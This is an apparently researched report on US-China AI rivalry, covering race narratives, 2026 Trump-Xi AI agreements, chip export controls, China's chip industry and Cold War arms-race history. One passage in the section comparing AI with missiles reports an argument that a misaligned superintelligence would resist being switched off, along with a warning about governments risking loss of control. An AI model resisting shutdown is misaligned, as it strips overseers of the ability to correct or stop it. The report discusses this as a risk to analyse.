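China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its national AI plan in July 2017. The plan's goals were for Chinese AI to match the most advanced in the world by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and make China the leading center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan described AI as a new field of international competition but dealt mainly with industry and research. It came two months after AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go, and nine months after the Obama administration published its own AI research strategy. So foreign progress probably influenced the plan, but the Chinese government also wanted a modern economy, which gave it plenty of other reasons to pursue AI.

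Recent Chinese plans have put more weight on using AI and on writing international rules for it. On July 26, 2025, three days after the American Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai. A month later the State Council set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents across the economy by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

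DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, surprised both countries in January 2025 with a reasoning model close to the best American ones. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that DeepSeek had joined the three to five American companies able to make models at or near the frontier. He thought its ability to stay there depended on how many chips it could get.

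Chinese leaders treated DeepSeek's success as a national one. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Li Qiang in January and attended Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders in February. Local governments and hospitals hurried to install the company's models. In April Xi told the Politburo that China should recognize the gaps in its AI and work harder to become self-reliant. He also warned of AI's risks.

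Some Chinese companies openly want AGI. Liang said in an interview in the summer of 2024 that this was his company's goal, and that he was short of advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence.

Chinese officials more often accuse the United States of seeking dominance. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan points out that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The state newspaper *Global Times* quoted three researchers who were also critical. Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to widen the American lead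 over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that give their models away.

Xiang pointed out that the plan's second step works best if China stays far behind, but the third step needs China's agreement. The measures that keep China behind make that agreement less likely.

On September 13, 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely in China. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match his own specialized programming within a year, and he regretted this. But he saw no point in holding back, because other companies would build the same models anyway. He stayed at DeepSeek partly because he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which he compared to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Like the American commission,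 Liu took the Manhattan Project as his model and put the other side in Germany's place.

Zhang finds that many Chinese analysts look for a coordinated plot against China and underestimate how sincerely some Americans believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he prefers democracy. The attendee could hardly believe that this was the whole reason. Butterfield thought that leaders cannot enter into the other side's fear of them, and the same seems true of people who read each other's papers and attend the same conferences.

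### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China talks or behaves, at least in public, as if it were trying to win. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's forecasts during the missile gap fit that pattern.

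Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues instead that Chinese developers are racing along other lines of progress because of the government's priorities and the constraints on the industry. The 2025 adoption targets fit the first reason. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise criticizes the belief, widespread in Washington, that one country will win the race to AGI and take everything.

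Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is about who tells the story, which could be true even if only Americans tell it. Official silence is weak evidence about a secretive government, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed. The constraints Brookings mentions also make Chinese behavior hard to interpret. A country that cannot buy enough advanced chips will concentrate on efficiency and adoption whether or not its leaders want to race, and they might change course if they had more chips.

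The best evidence that China is racing comes from its companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba have announced the same goals as their American rivals, and they would need the government's permission, or at least its tolerance, to pursue them. Evidence about the government is more ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence," but the Chinese term can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. Press reports in early 2025 said that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. That is a step toward the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues did not see, though the authorities could also have wanted to protect trade secrets or prevent arrests.

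China is competing hard in AI, and some of its companies want superintelligence, but there is much less evidence that its government has made reaching superintelligence first a national goal. The same is partly true of the American government, which talks about winning but has loosened its limits on chip sales to China several times. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently been racing either.

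### How a false belief in a race could make itself true

Suppose China's leaders want AI mainly for factories, hospitals and government offices, but American officials believe China is racing to build superintelligence. The Americans speed up their own work, put off safety rules and restrict what China can buy. Chinese leaders know they were not racing, so they interpret these moves as an attempt to dominate China. They also have to consider that superintelligence may be as powerful as the Americans believe. They put more money into the most advanced research and keep more of it secret. American analysts notice the spending and secrecy and conclude that China was racing from the start.

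The first half of this sequence has already happened. American officials describe a race, and the administration cites it as a reason to cut regulation. Chinese officials accuse the United States of seeking hegemony. There is little evidence for the second half. Liu's post shows that one engineer works harder, or at least stays in his job, because he distrusts an American company, and Zhang reports overwhelming support for him among Chinese technologists online. But nobody has shown that the Chinese government moved money into superintelligence because of what Americans said. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the idea takes hold.

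In Richardson's equations, an error of this kind works like an extra motive for arming. In the earlier example, where the rival had no motive of its own, the first state settled at 13.3 units and the rival at 6.7. If the first state always believes that the rival has 20 more units than it does, the first state settles at 26.7 and the rival at 13.3, so the first state's mistake doubles the rival's arms. Unlike that rival, China would build a great deal of AI whatever the Americans did, but the mistake would add to its program in the same way.

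Bauschard, citing a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, raises a more dangerous possibility. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, or disrupt the American effort before its lead became permanent. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war is unlikely for now, because both countries have nuclear weapons and most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They are less sure what a government would do if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

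### What a real rival would gain from American restraint

The advice changes if China is racing. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that winning is what matters and argues that an American slowdown would help China. This argument applies the deterrence model to AI. It finds some support in the Soviet biological weapons program, which grew after Nixon ended the American one. Like that program's backers, Chinese companies have their own reasons for building AI, and they would probably not stop because American companies had.

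Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that even people who worry about safety should want the United States to race, because it could later "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do extra safety work when that mattered most. This is close to Amodei's rule. A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up part of it, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. They also note that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the Americans get far ahead without attacking first.

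Many of the measures under discussion would not reduce America's lead by much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that what safety advocates might ask for next, chiefly outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, would cost perhaps another 1 percent on top of the current bills. Most advocates of a complete pause want a treaty that China would also sign. Few people are proposing a unilateral halt, which China would exploit.

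The Chinese reaction to Amodei is a small piece of evidence about how Beijing would interpret American restraint. Sakharov thought Stalin and Beria would have seen an American halt on the hydrogen bomb as a trick or a sign of weakness. China's commerce ministry similarly called Amodei's proposal to slow down a bid for hegemony. But Amodei had attached a demand for tighter limits on China, so the ministry had something real to object to. Its response does not show how it would treat a slowdown without such a demand.

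### How AI differs from missiles

A country builds an ICBM to threaten or deter another country, but it would build AI even if it had no enemies, for medicine, manufacturing and office work. The term h in Richardson's equations, which represents motives that do not depend on the rival, is therefore much larger for AI than for any weapon in the earlier cases. These civilian uses also mean that a rival cannot tell what an AI program is for by looking at it, because a model that is good at writing software may also be good at breaking into it.

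In Jervis's scheme, AI therefore belongs in the row where offensive and defensive weapons look alike. It is unclear whether AI favors attack. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could make a retaliatory force worthless by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running an impenetrable missile defense. Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had devised them. If he is wrong, or if leaders merely think he is, AI belongs in the most dangerous of Jervis's four situations.

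Private companies build the leading models, and they race one another as well as China. Karpf describes a few companies competing for market share and investors' money, as they would even without China. An agreement between the two governments would therefore have to bind companies that each have reasons to cheat. These companies are also among officials' main sources of information about how far ahead or behind the other country is, and they have a financial interest in what officials conclude.

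AI capabilities are harder to measure than missiles are to count. Satellites could photograph launchers, which settled the missile gap and later made it possible to verify the SALT I freeze. They can also photograph data centers, but the images don't show what the models inside can do. By one set of estimates that Bauschard cites, the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China, but sources define a data center differently, and the count doesn't show how anyone uses the machines. Tests of the models are imprecise and often misleading, according to Rendall and colleagues, and a company can keep its best model to itself. Two governments could look at the same evidence and both believe they were ahead, or both believe they were behind.

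Bauschard also asks what it means to lead in AI. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A lead matters militarily when it lets one side do something its rival cannot prevent, such as disabling the rival's weapons through a cyberattack. A ranking of models does not measure that ability.

The largest difference is that the winners of earlier competitions controlled the weapons they had built, whereas the builder of an AI system might lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence whose goals differed from its makers' would have reasons to resist being switched off, because a shutdown would prevent it from reaching almost any goal. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.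 Safety precautions slow development, so a country that expects to lose everything by coming second has a reason to skip them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

A shared danger also gives enemies a reason to cooperate. Bohr hoped in 1944 that the atomic bomb would have that effect, but Stalin never saw it as a common problem. For AI to be different, both governments would have to believe in the danger. Amodei plainly believes in it, but many of the Chinese technologists Zhang quotes think he is an alarmist. They worry more about what an American company would do with AI that it did control.

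### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi took up the subject during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Before the visit, economic officials from both countries discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* in Hürriyet Daily News.

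The American and Chinese governments announced almost the same results. They would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

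The two governments used different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents," while the Chinese text refers to AI throughout. ChinaTechNews.com prints the two texts side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed "super intelligence" instead. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government did not use it in its own announcement. The American wording could mislead readers into thinking that the talks were specifically about AI that far exceeds people, when the two countries had agreed to talk about AI in general.

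Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific Rim countries. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but vaguer, because a person who spends a few seconds approving a computer's list of targets is still involved in the decision. An official's description in an interview is also weaker evidence of an agreement than a text published by both governments.

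The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that Trump and Xi had agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. According to the same report, Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not tried to define it. They still disagreed on regulation, with Xi calling for cooperation on safety and Trump rejecting global rules, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They also did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (rules that forbid selling listed goods or technology abroad without a license), according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

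None of these agreements limits what either country can build. The incident channel could still be useful, because each government might otherwise mistake an accident with the other's AI for an attack. It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place.

### The five questions

American fears of China have been partly correct. China is a capable competitor, and DeepSeek's models came closer to the best American ones in 2025 than many people had expected. In 2024 there was little public evidence for the narrower fear behind the commission's proposal, that the Chinese government was racing to AGI, and there is only somewhat more now.

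Neither country's program began as a response to the other's talk of a race. OpenAI's founders set out to build AGI in 2015, before China had a national AI plan. China adopted that plan seven years before the commission's report, and Liang announced DeepSeek's goal of AGI months before the report. The American race narrative may still have changed how urgently Chinese companies and officials work.

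There is almost no record of what American and Chinese leaders say about AI in private. Historians of SDI have Kataev's notebooks and Politburo minutes, but the sources on AI are speeches, plans, essays and press interviews, nearly all meant to persuade. Liu's post is more candid than most, since he admitted leaving one thought unfinished for fear of the censors, but he is an engineer and does not set policy.

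China has responded both symmetrically and asymmetrically. Its companies build the same kind of large models as American companies, but they also give many of them away, and the government stresses adoption over having the single best system. Free models weaken American companies' hold on the market, which is what Liu wants, but they are also a sensible way for any company that is behind to win customers, so they are harder to attribute to a rival's actions than a missile decoy is.

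No one knows how China would respond to American restraint, because the United States has not tried it. A slowdown would probably not change most of the Chinese program, since most of it serves Chinese industry. It might make the rest somewhat less urgent and secretive, or it might give DeepSeek and Alibaba time to catch up. The risk is smallest if the Americans slow by less than their lead, as Amodei proposes, because they could speed up again if China did not respond. Smyth made a similar argument for holding back on the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

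## US chip export controls and China's drive to make its own AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has also tried to keep its lead in AI by restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines that make them. China had been trying to build its own chip industry for decades, and by late 2026 it was turning away American chips that Washington was willing to sell.

### Why computing power limits AI

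Training an AI model means using huge amounts of data to adjust billions of numbers, all through arithmetic. The H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 from the American company Nvidia, can in theory do about 10^15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that. Training a model that needs 10^26 operations would take about a month with 100,000 of these chips, almost ten months with 10,000, and about eight years with 1,000, by which time the model would be obsolete.

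Companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. A company short of chips has to train smaller models, take longer, or find more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did.

Withholding chips can work because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In 1945 Groves tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium, but the Soviets found plenty in their zone of Germany. China would instead have to learn to build some of the most complicated machines in the world.

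### What the rules covered and how they changed

The rules of October 7, 2022, required a license to sell China any chip that combined very fast arithmetic with very fast links to other chips. They also restricted exports of American equipment for making advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories that made them. The rules were meant to keep the best processors from China's military and surveillance agencies, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader goal, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible.

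Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just within the export limits. Its A800 was an A100 with slower links to other chips. When Washington extended the limits to cover the A800 in 2023, Nvidia offered the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed.

The sources for most of the later changes in the table are Becher, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The source for the May 2026 entry is Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

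| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licenses for chips such as the A100 and for advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Extended the rules to the slowed-down versions Nvidia had made for China |
| December 2024 | Restricted fast memory and more equipment |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Halted sales of the H20 |
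| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, for a 15 percent fee |
| January 2026 | Began approving H200 sales case by case, with a 25 percent tariff |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a license |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies |

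The decision to allow H200 sales was the largest reversal, because that chip does more than six times as much arithmetic as the H20. The decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control agency, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

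The November 2026 rule instead tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries, which *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes as a way around the existing restrictions. A seller now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit equals about 760 H200s, which would take about ten years to train the model in the earlier example. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

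A Chinese company could therefore get a license to buy thousands of H200s but might be unable to rent a thousand of them in Malaysia. The policy has changed so often that no Chinese planner could safely rely on American chips, even when Washington was allowing sales.

### What China was doing before 2022

The Chinese government had funded chipmaking projects since at least the 1990s, and in 2014 it began spending much more. It set up a national fund of about 139 billion yuan (some $22 billion), known as the Big Fund, to invest in chip companies. At that time China was spending about as much on imported chips as on imported oil. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, called for domestic suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

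American sanctions on individual companies then made the goal urgent. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month, and survived because Trump lifted the ban that July. In May 2019 the department put Huawei, a much larger company, on its Entity List of foreign organizations that American companies cannot supply without a license. A year later it extended the restrictions to foreign factories that used American technology, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. Meanwhile, the Dutch government, under American pressure, kept ASML from delivering an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer.

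By October 2022 China already had much of what it would later build on. Huawei had introduced an AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019, though TSMC made it. SMIC was shipping chips of the 7-nanometer generation by 2021. (Chipmakers name each generation by a length, and a smaller number means a newer one with more circuits in the same space.)

But China was far short of its targets. According to the research firm IC Insights, factories in China supplied only 16.7 percent of the Chinese chip market in 2021, and foreign-owned factories made most of that. In the summer of 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained managers of the Big Fund.

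The 2014 and 2015 plans came before these sanctions, so the United States did not cause China's ambition to make its own chips. But the years just before 2022 are a poor baseline for judging the controls, because American pressure was already affecting Chinese decisions.

### What changed afterward

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the national chip fund's latest round | 204 billion yuan (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |
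| Chipmaking equipment sold in China | $30 billion (2021) | $50 billion (2024) |
| SMIC's revenue | $5.4 billion (2021) | $8.0 billion (2024) |
| SMIC's best process | 7-nanometer class (2021) | 5-nanometer class (late 2025) |
| China's chip imports | $433 billion (2021) | $386 billion (2024) |
| Nvidia AI chips shipped in China | About 1.2 million (first half of 2025) | 678,000 (first half of 2026) |
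| Huawei AI chips shipped in China | More than 300,000 (first half of 2025) | 572,000 (first half of 2026) |

The fund's third round came five years after the second, the same interval as between the first two, so it may not have been a response to the controls. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first. Had the third grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan, and it was about 15 percent larger than that. The difference is only a rough measure of what the 2022 rules added, because the second round itself followed the ZTE and Huawei sanctions and the fund pays for every kind of chip.

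At the start of China's drive to depend less on foreign suppliers, its factories bought much more foreign equipment, partly to stock up before Washington could restrict more of it.

The last two rows come from the research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped roughly 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, and Huawei at most about 270,000 more. Smaller companies made up some of the difference. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 percent of the market and Cambricon 5 percent, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers IDC tracks increased their shipments. At the end of September a Huawei chairman, Eric Xu, claimed the company's chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's count for the first half does not support this claim, though it could have become true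 later in the year.

Chip counts overstate how far China has caught up, because Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei makes up for this by linking hundreds of them into one system, which uses much more electricity. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. One reason is that most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software. Huawei wants its chips to be able to run every AI model, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (The Irish Times, 2026).

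### Smuggled and disguised chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were H100s, they would have as much computing power as more than 900,000 of the H20s that Nvidia was selling legally. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on court cases, resellers' advertisements and gaps in trade records.

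The largest suspected case of diversion involves Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. It made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Huawei also used other companies to place orders with TSMC. CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend dies this way. A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's computing, and Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained two, so these dies were enough for about a million chips. Some of the "Chinese" chips in IDC's figures therefore probably contained dies made in Taiwan, and Huawei's sales don't reliably show what Chinese factories can produce.

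The hidden stock may also help explain why an American forecast was too low. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC counted more than 300,000 shipped in the first six months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kessler was talking about production and IDC counts shipments. American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the later 1960s were also too low.

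### Did the controls create the industry or slow it?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the spirit and government support to move faster. He was trying to win back a market worth billions of dollars, but his explanation is plausible. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy slower Huawei chips and rewrite their software for them. The controls brought Huawei customers that subsidies had not, and engineers improve a chip faster when large companies use it every day.

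The evidence that the controls slowed China comes mainly from Chinese chip factories. SMIC reached the 7-nanometer class about three years after TSMC, and the 5-nanometer class more than five years after. It has had to print fine circuits in several passes on older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Much of SMIC's delay stems from the machine that ASML could not deliver in 2019, and the 2022 rules made its absence harder to work around. The controls have also helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Chinese developers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

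Electric cars and airliners were also part of the Made in China 2025 plan. China became the leading maker of electric cars without any foreign embargo on batteries or motors, which suggests that subsidies and a huge home market can be enough to build an industry. Chinese airlines could still buy from Boeing and Airbus and kept doing so, and the domestic plane is still a minor competitor. Before 2022, chips were more like airliners, because the foreign product was much better and customers could buy it. That favors Huang's view of the market for AI chips.

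A better test would be whether the big Chinese internet companies bought more from Huawei after each American restriction and less after each relaxation. If they did, the controls were creating the demand. The relaxations of 2025 and 2026 could have provided this test, but the Chinese government discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and held back approval for large imports of its H200 in 2026. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, more than all the AI chips Huawei had shipped in the first half of the year. Each was also more powerful than a Huawei chip. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

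Chinese companies wanted the American chips, but their government blocked most of the purchases, so lifting the controls no longer undoes their effect. The refusal could reflect an ambition to make chips at home that is much older than the controls, a fear that Washington would cut off supplies again once Chinese companies depended on them, or both. Records of why Beijing held back the H200s, or of how officials set the size of the 2024 fund, would help separate the two motives, but none are public.

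The evidence so far suggests that the controls delayed China's best chips and made them scarcer, but also gave Chinese chipmakers a much larger market. Without the controls, China would still have kept investing in chips, but Huawei would probably have sold far fewer AI chips, and Chinese AI developers would have had far more computing power. The delay is very valuable to the United States if the next few years of AI matter most, but if the competition lasts for decades, Washington has given up a supply of chips that it could have threatened to cut off later.

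### China's countermoves

At first China did little more than complain to the World Trade Organization and bar some of its companies from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker. Its strongest means of retaliation is its control over the supply of raw materials. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, missiles and factory machines. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is needed for some specialized chips.

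| Step by the United States or an ally | Chinese step | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, June 30, 2023 | Licenses for gallium and germanium, July 3 | 3 |
| New US limits on memory and equipment, December 2, 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, December 3 | 1 |
| New US tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths, April 4 | 2 |
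| US blacklist extended to subsidiaries, September 29, 2025 | Much wider rare earth controls, October 9 | 10 |

Chinese officials must have had these rules ready, since no government writes them in a day or two. Soviet designers likewise seem to have had a proposal for Kontakt ready. The timing still shows what China was responding to, although the April 2025 step responded to tariffs, not chip rules. The October 2025 controls also copied an American method. Washington claims authority over foreign products that use American technology, and the Chinese controls required licenses for some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value.

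Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, and three weeks later he and Xi agreed to suspend both the blacklist extension and the wider rare earth controls for a year. China's retaliation had won a concession, which gives Beijing a reason to keep such controls available. China's use of rare earth controls has also pushed the United States to build up its own supply, as China did with chips. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

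On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of AI agents for sensitive government and military uses and of models trained on the most sensitive national data. It would also restrict methods for designing certain stacked AI chips, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Exporting a model's core technology would require a license if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or if it ranks among the world's ten best. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which is a large exemption because many leading Chinese models are free to download.

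The commerce ministry said the draft targeted no country and was partly meant to prevent misuse, such as using AI to write malicious software. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the journalist Rong Zhihui (2026) traces the draft largely to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing ordered the companies to undo the sale in April 2026. If Rong is right, the draft was more a response to an American purchase than to American chip rules. Unlike the rare earth cases, it did not closely follow a particular American restriction.

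The American rule on rented chips came a month after the Chinese draft but was not a reply to it either. American officials had been arguing since at least June over gaps in the rules for Chinese companies abroad.

The United States and China were in an action-reaction spiral of trade restrictions in 2024 and 2025. Each side responded quickly, cited the other's actions and threatened something the other needed, and they backed off together. The growth of China's chip industry fits this pattern less well. American controls made the industry larger, but the United States did not keep tightening the controls as the industry grew, and it sold China better chips in 2026 than in 2024.

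Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that Chinese participants at the AI conference in Shanghai were now more bothered by export controls and blacklistings than by tariffs. Several argued that a shortage of chips makes AI less safe because it leaves developers less computing power for testing. They have an interest in making that argument, and the report also finds that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations. The gesture the participants most wanted from Washington was to take Chinese companies off its blacklist. That might improve relations, but after Beijing's treatment of the H200, it would be unlikely to make China depend on American chips again.

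## What studies across many arms competitions have found

Historians can explain any single arms competition, including the one over chips, in several ways, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the first move. Other researchers have looked for patterns over longer periods or across more countries. Few of them think rivals simply copy each other, but they disagree about how much one side's arms influence the other's, partly because they count different things as a reaction.

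### Histories from secret files

In 1973 Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe finished a classified study of Soviet and American weapons decisions for RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. They found that the two countries reacted to each other slowly and irregularly, and in such varied ways that "no general theory or model of interaction covers them satisfactorily" (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, *A Misleading Metaphor*, 2023).

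The next year Defense Secretary James Schlesinger commissioned a much larger history. In 1981 Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Wolfe, working with the Pentagon historian Alfred Goldberg, completed the *History of the Strategic Arms Competition*, which covers 1945 to 1972. They concluded that neither country had developed its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other, and that the record showed "complex patterns of mutual influence" (quoted in Trachtenberg et al.).

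This history does not fully support the critics of the action-reaction theory, who often cite it. May and his co-authors also rejected "inexorable Soviet designs" and the momentum of science as general explanations. They denied only that the two sides reacted directly and at once. A new missile takes years to develop, so a Soviet leader who decided in 1965 to answer an American build-up of 1961 would look slow and selective in the files, even though the build-up had influenced him.

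The history draws on a huge collection of secret American documents but, like most American work of its time, could only infer Soviet reasons from the outside. Its agreement with the RAND study is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Wolfe worked on both.

### What Soviet officials remembered

John Hines, a specialist on the Soviet military and former US Army officer, went to Moscow in 1990 to interview the people who had made the decisions. He and two co-authors wrote up the interviews for the Pentagon in 1995, and his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), describes his method. Soviet files from after 1963 were almost all closed, so he questioned generals, weapons designers and party officials. He asked them the same questions, separately where he could, and went back to many of them over several years.

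Hines found that the kinds of weapons the Soviets built and the numbers they built had different causes. In technology, they mostly reacted to and imitated the Americans. They quickly followed the United States in developing MIRVs. They also built the Buran space shuttle, over the Defense Ministry's objections, because they wrongly believed that the American shuttle was a military system.

The defense industry was mainly responsible for the number of Soviet weapons. Brezhnev had risen through the industry and disliked saying no to anyone, so the country was once developing 12 ICBMs at the same time. Factories kept making obsolete tanks after better ones were in production. When some officials proposed cutting back on missiles, the industry objected that people would lose their jobs, according to Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S.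 Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). In 1976 Dmitri Ustinov, who had spent his career running arms production, became defense minister. General Makhmut Gareev told Hines that the military felt it "had been taken over by the enemy."

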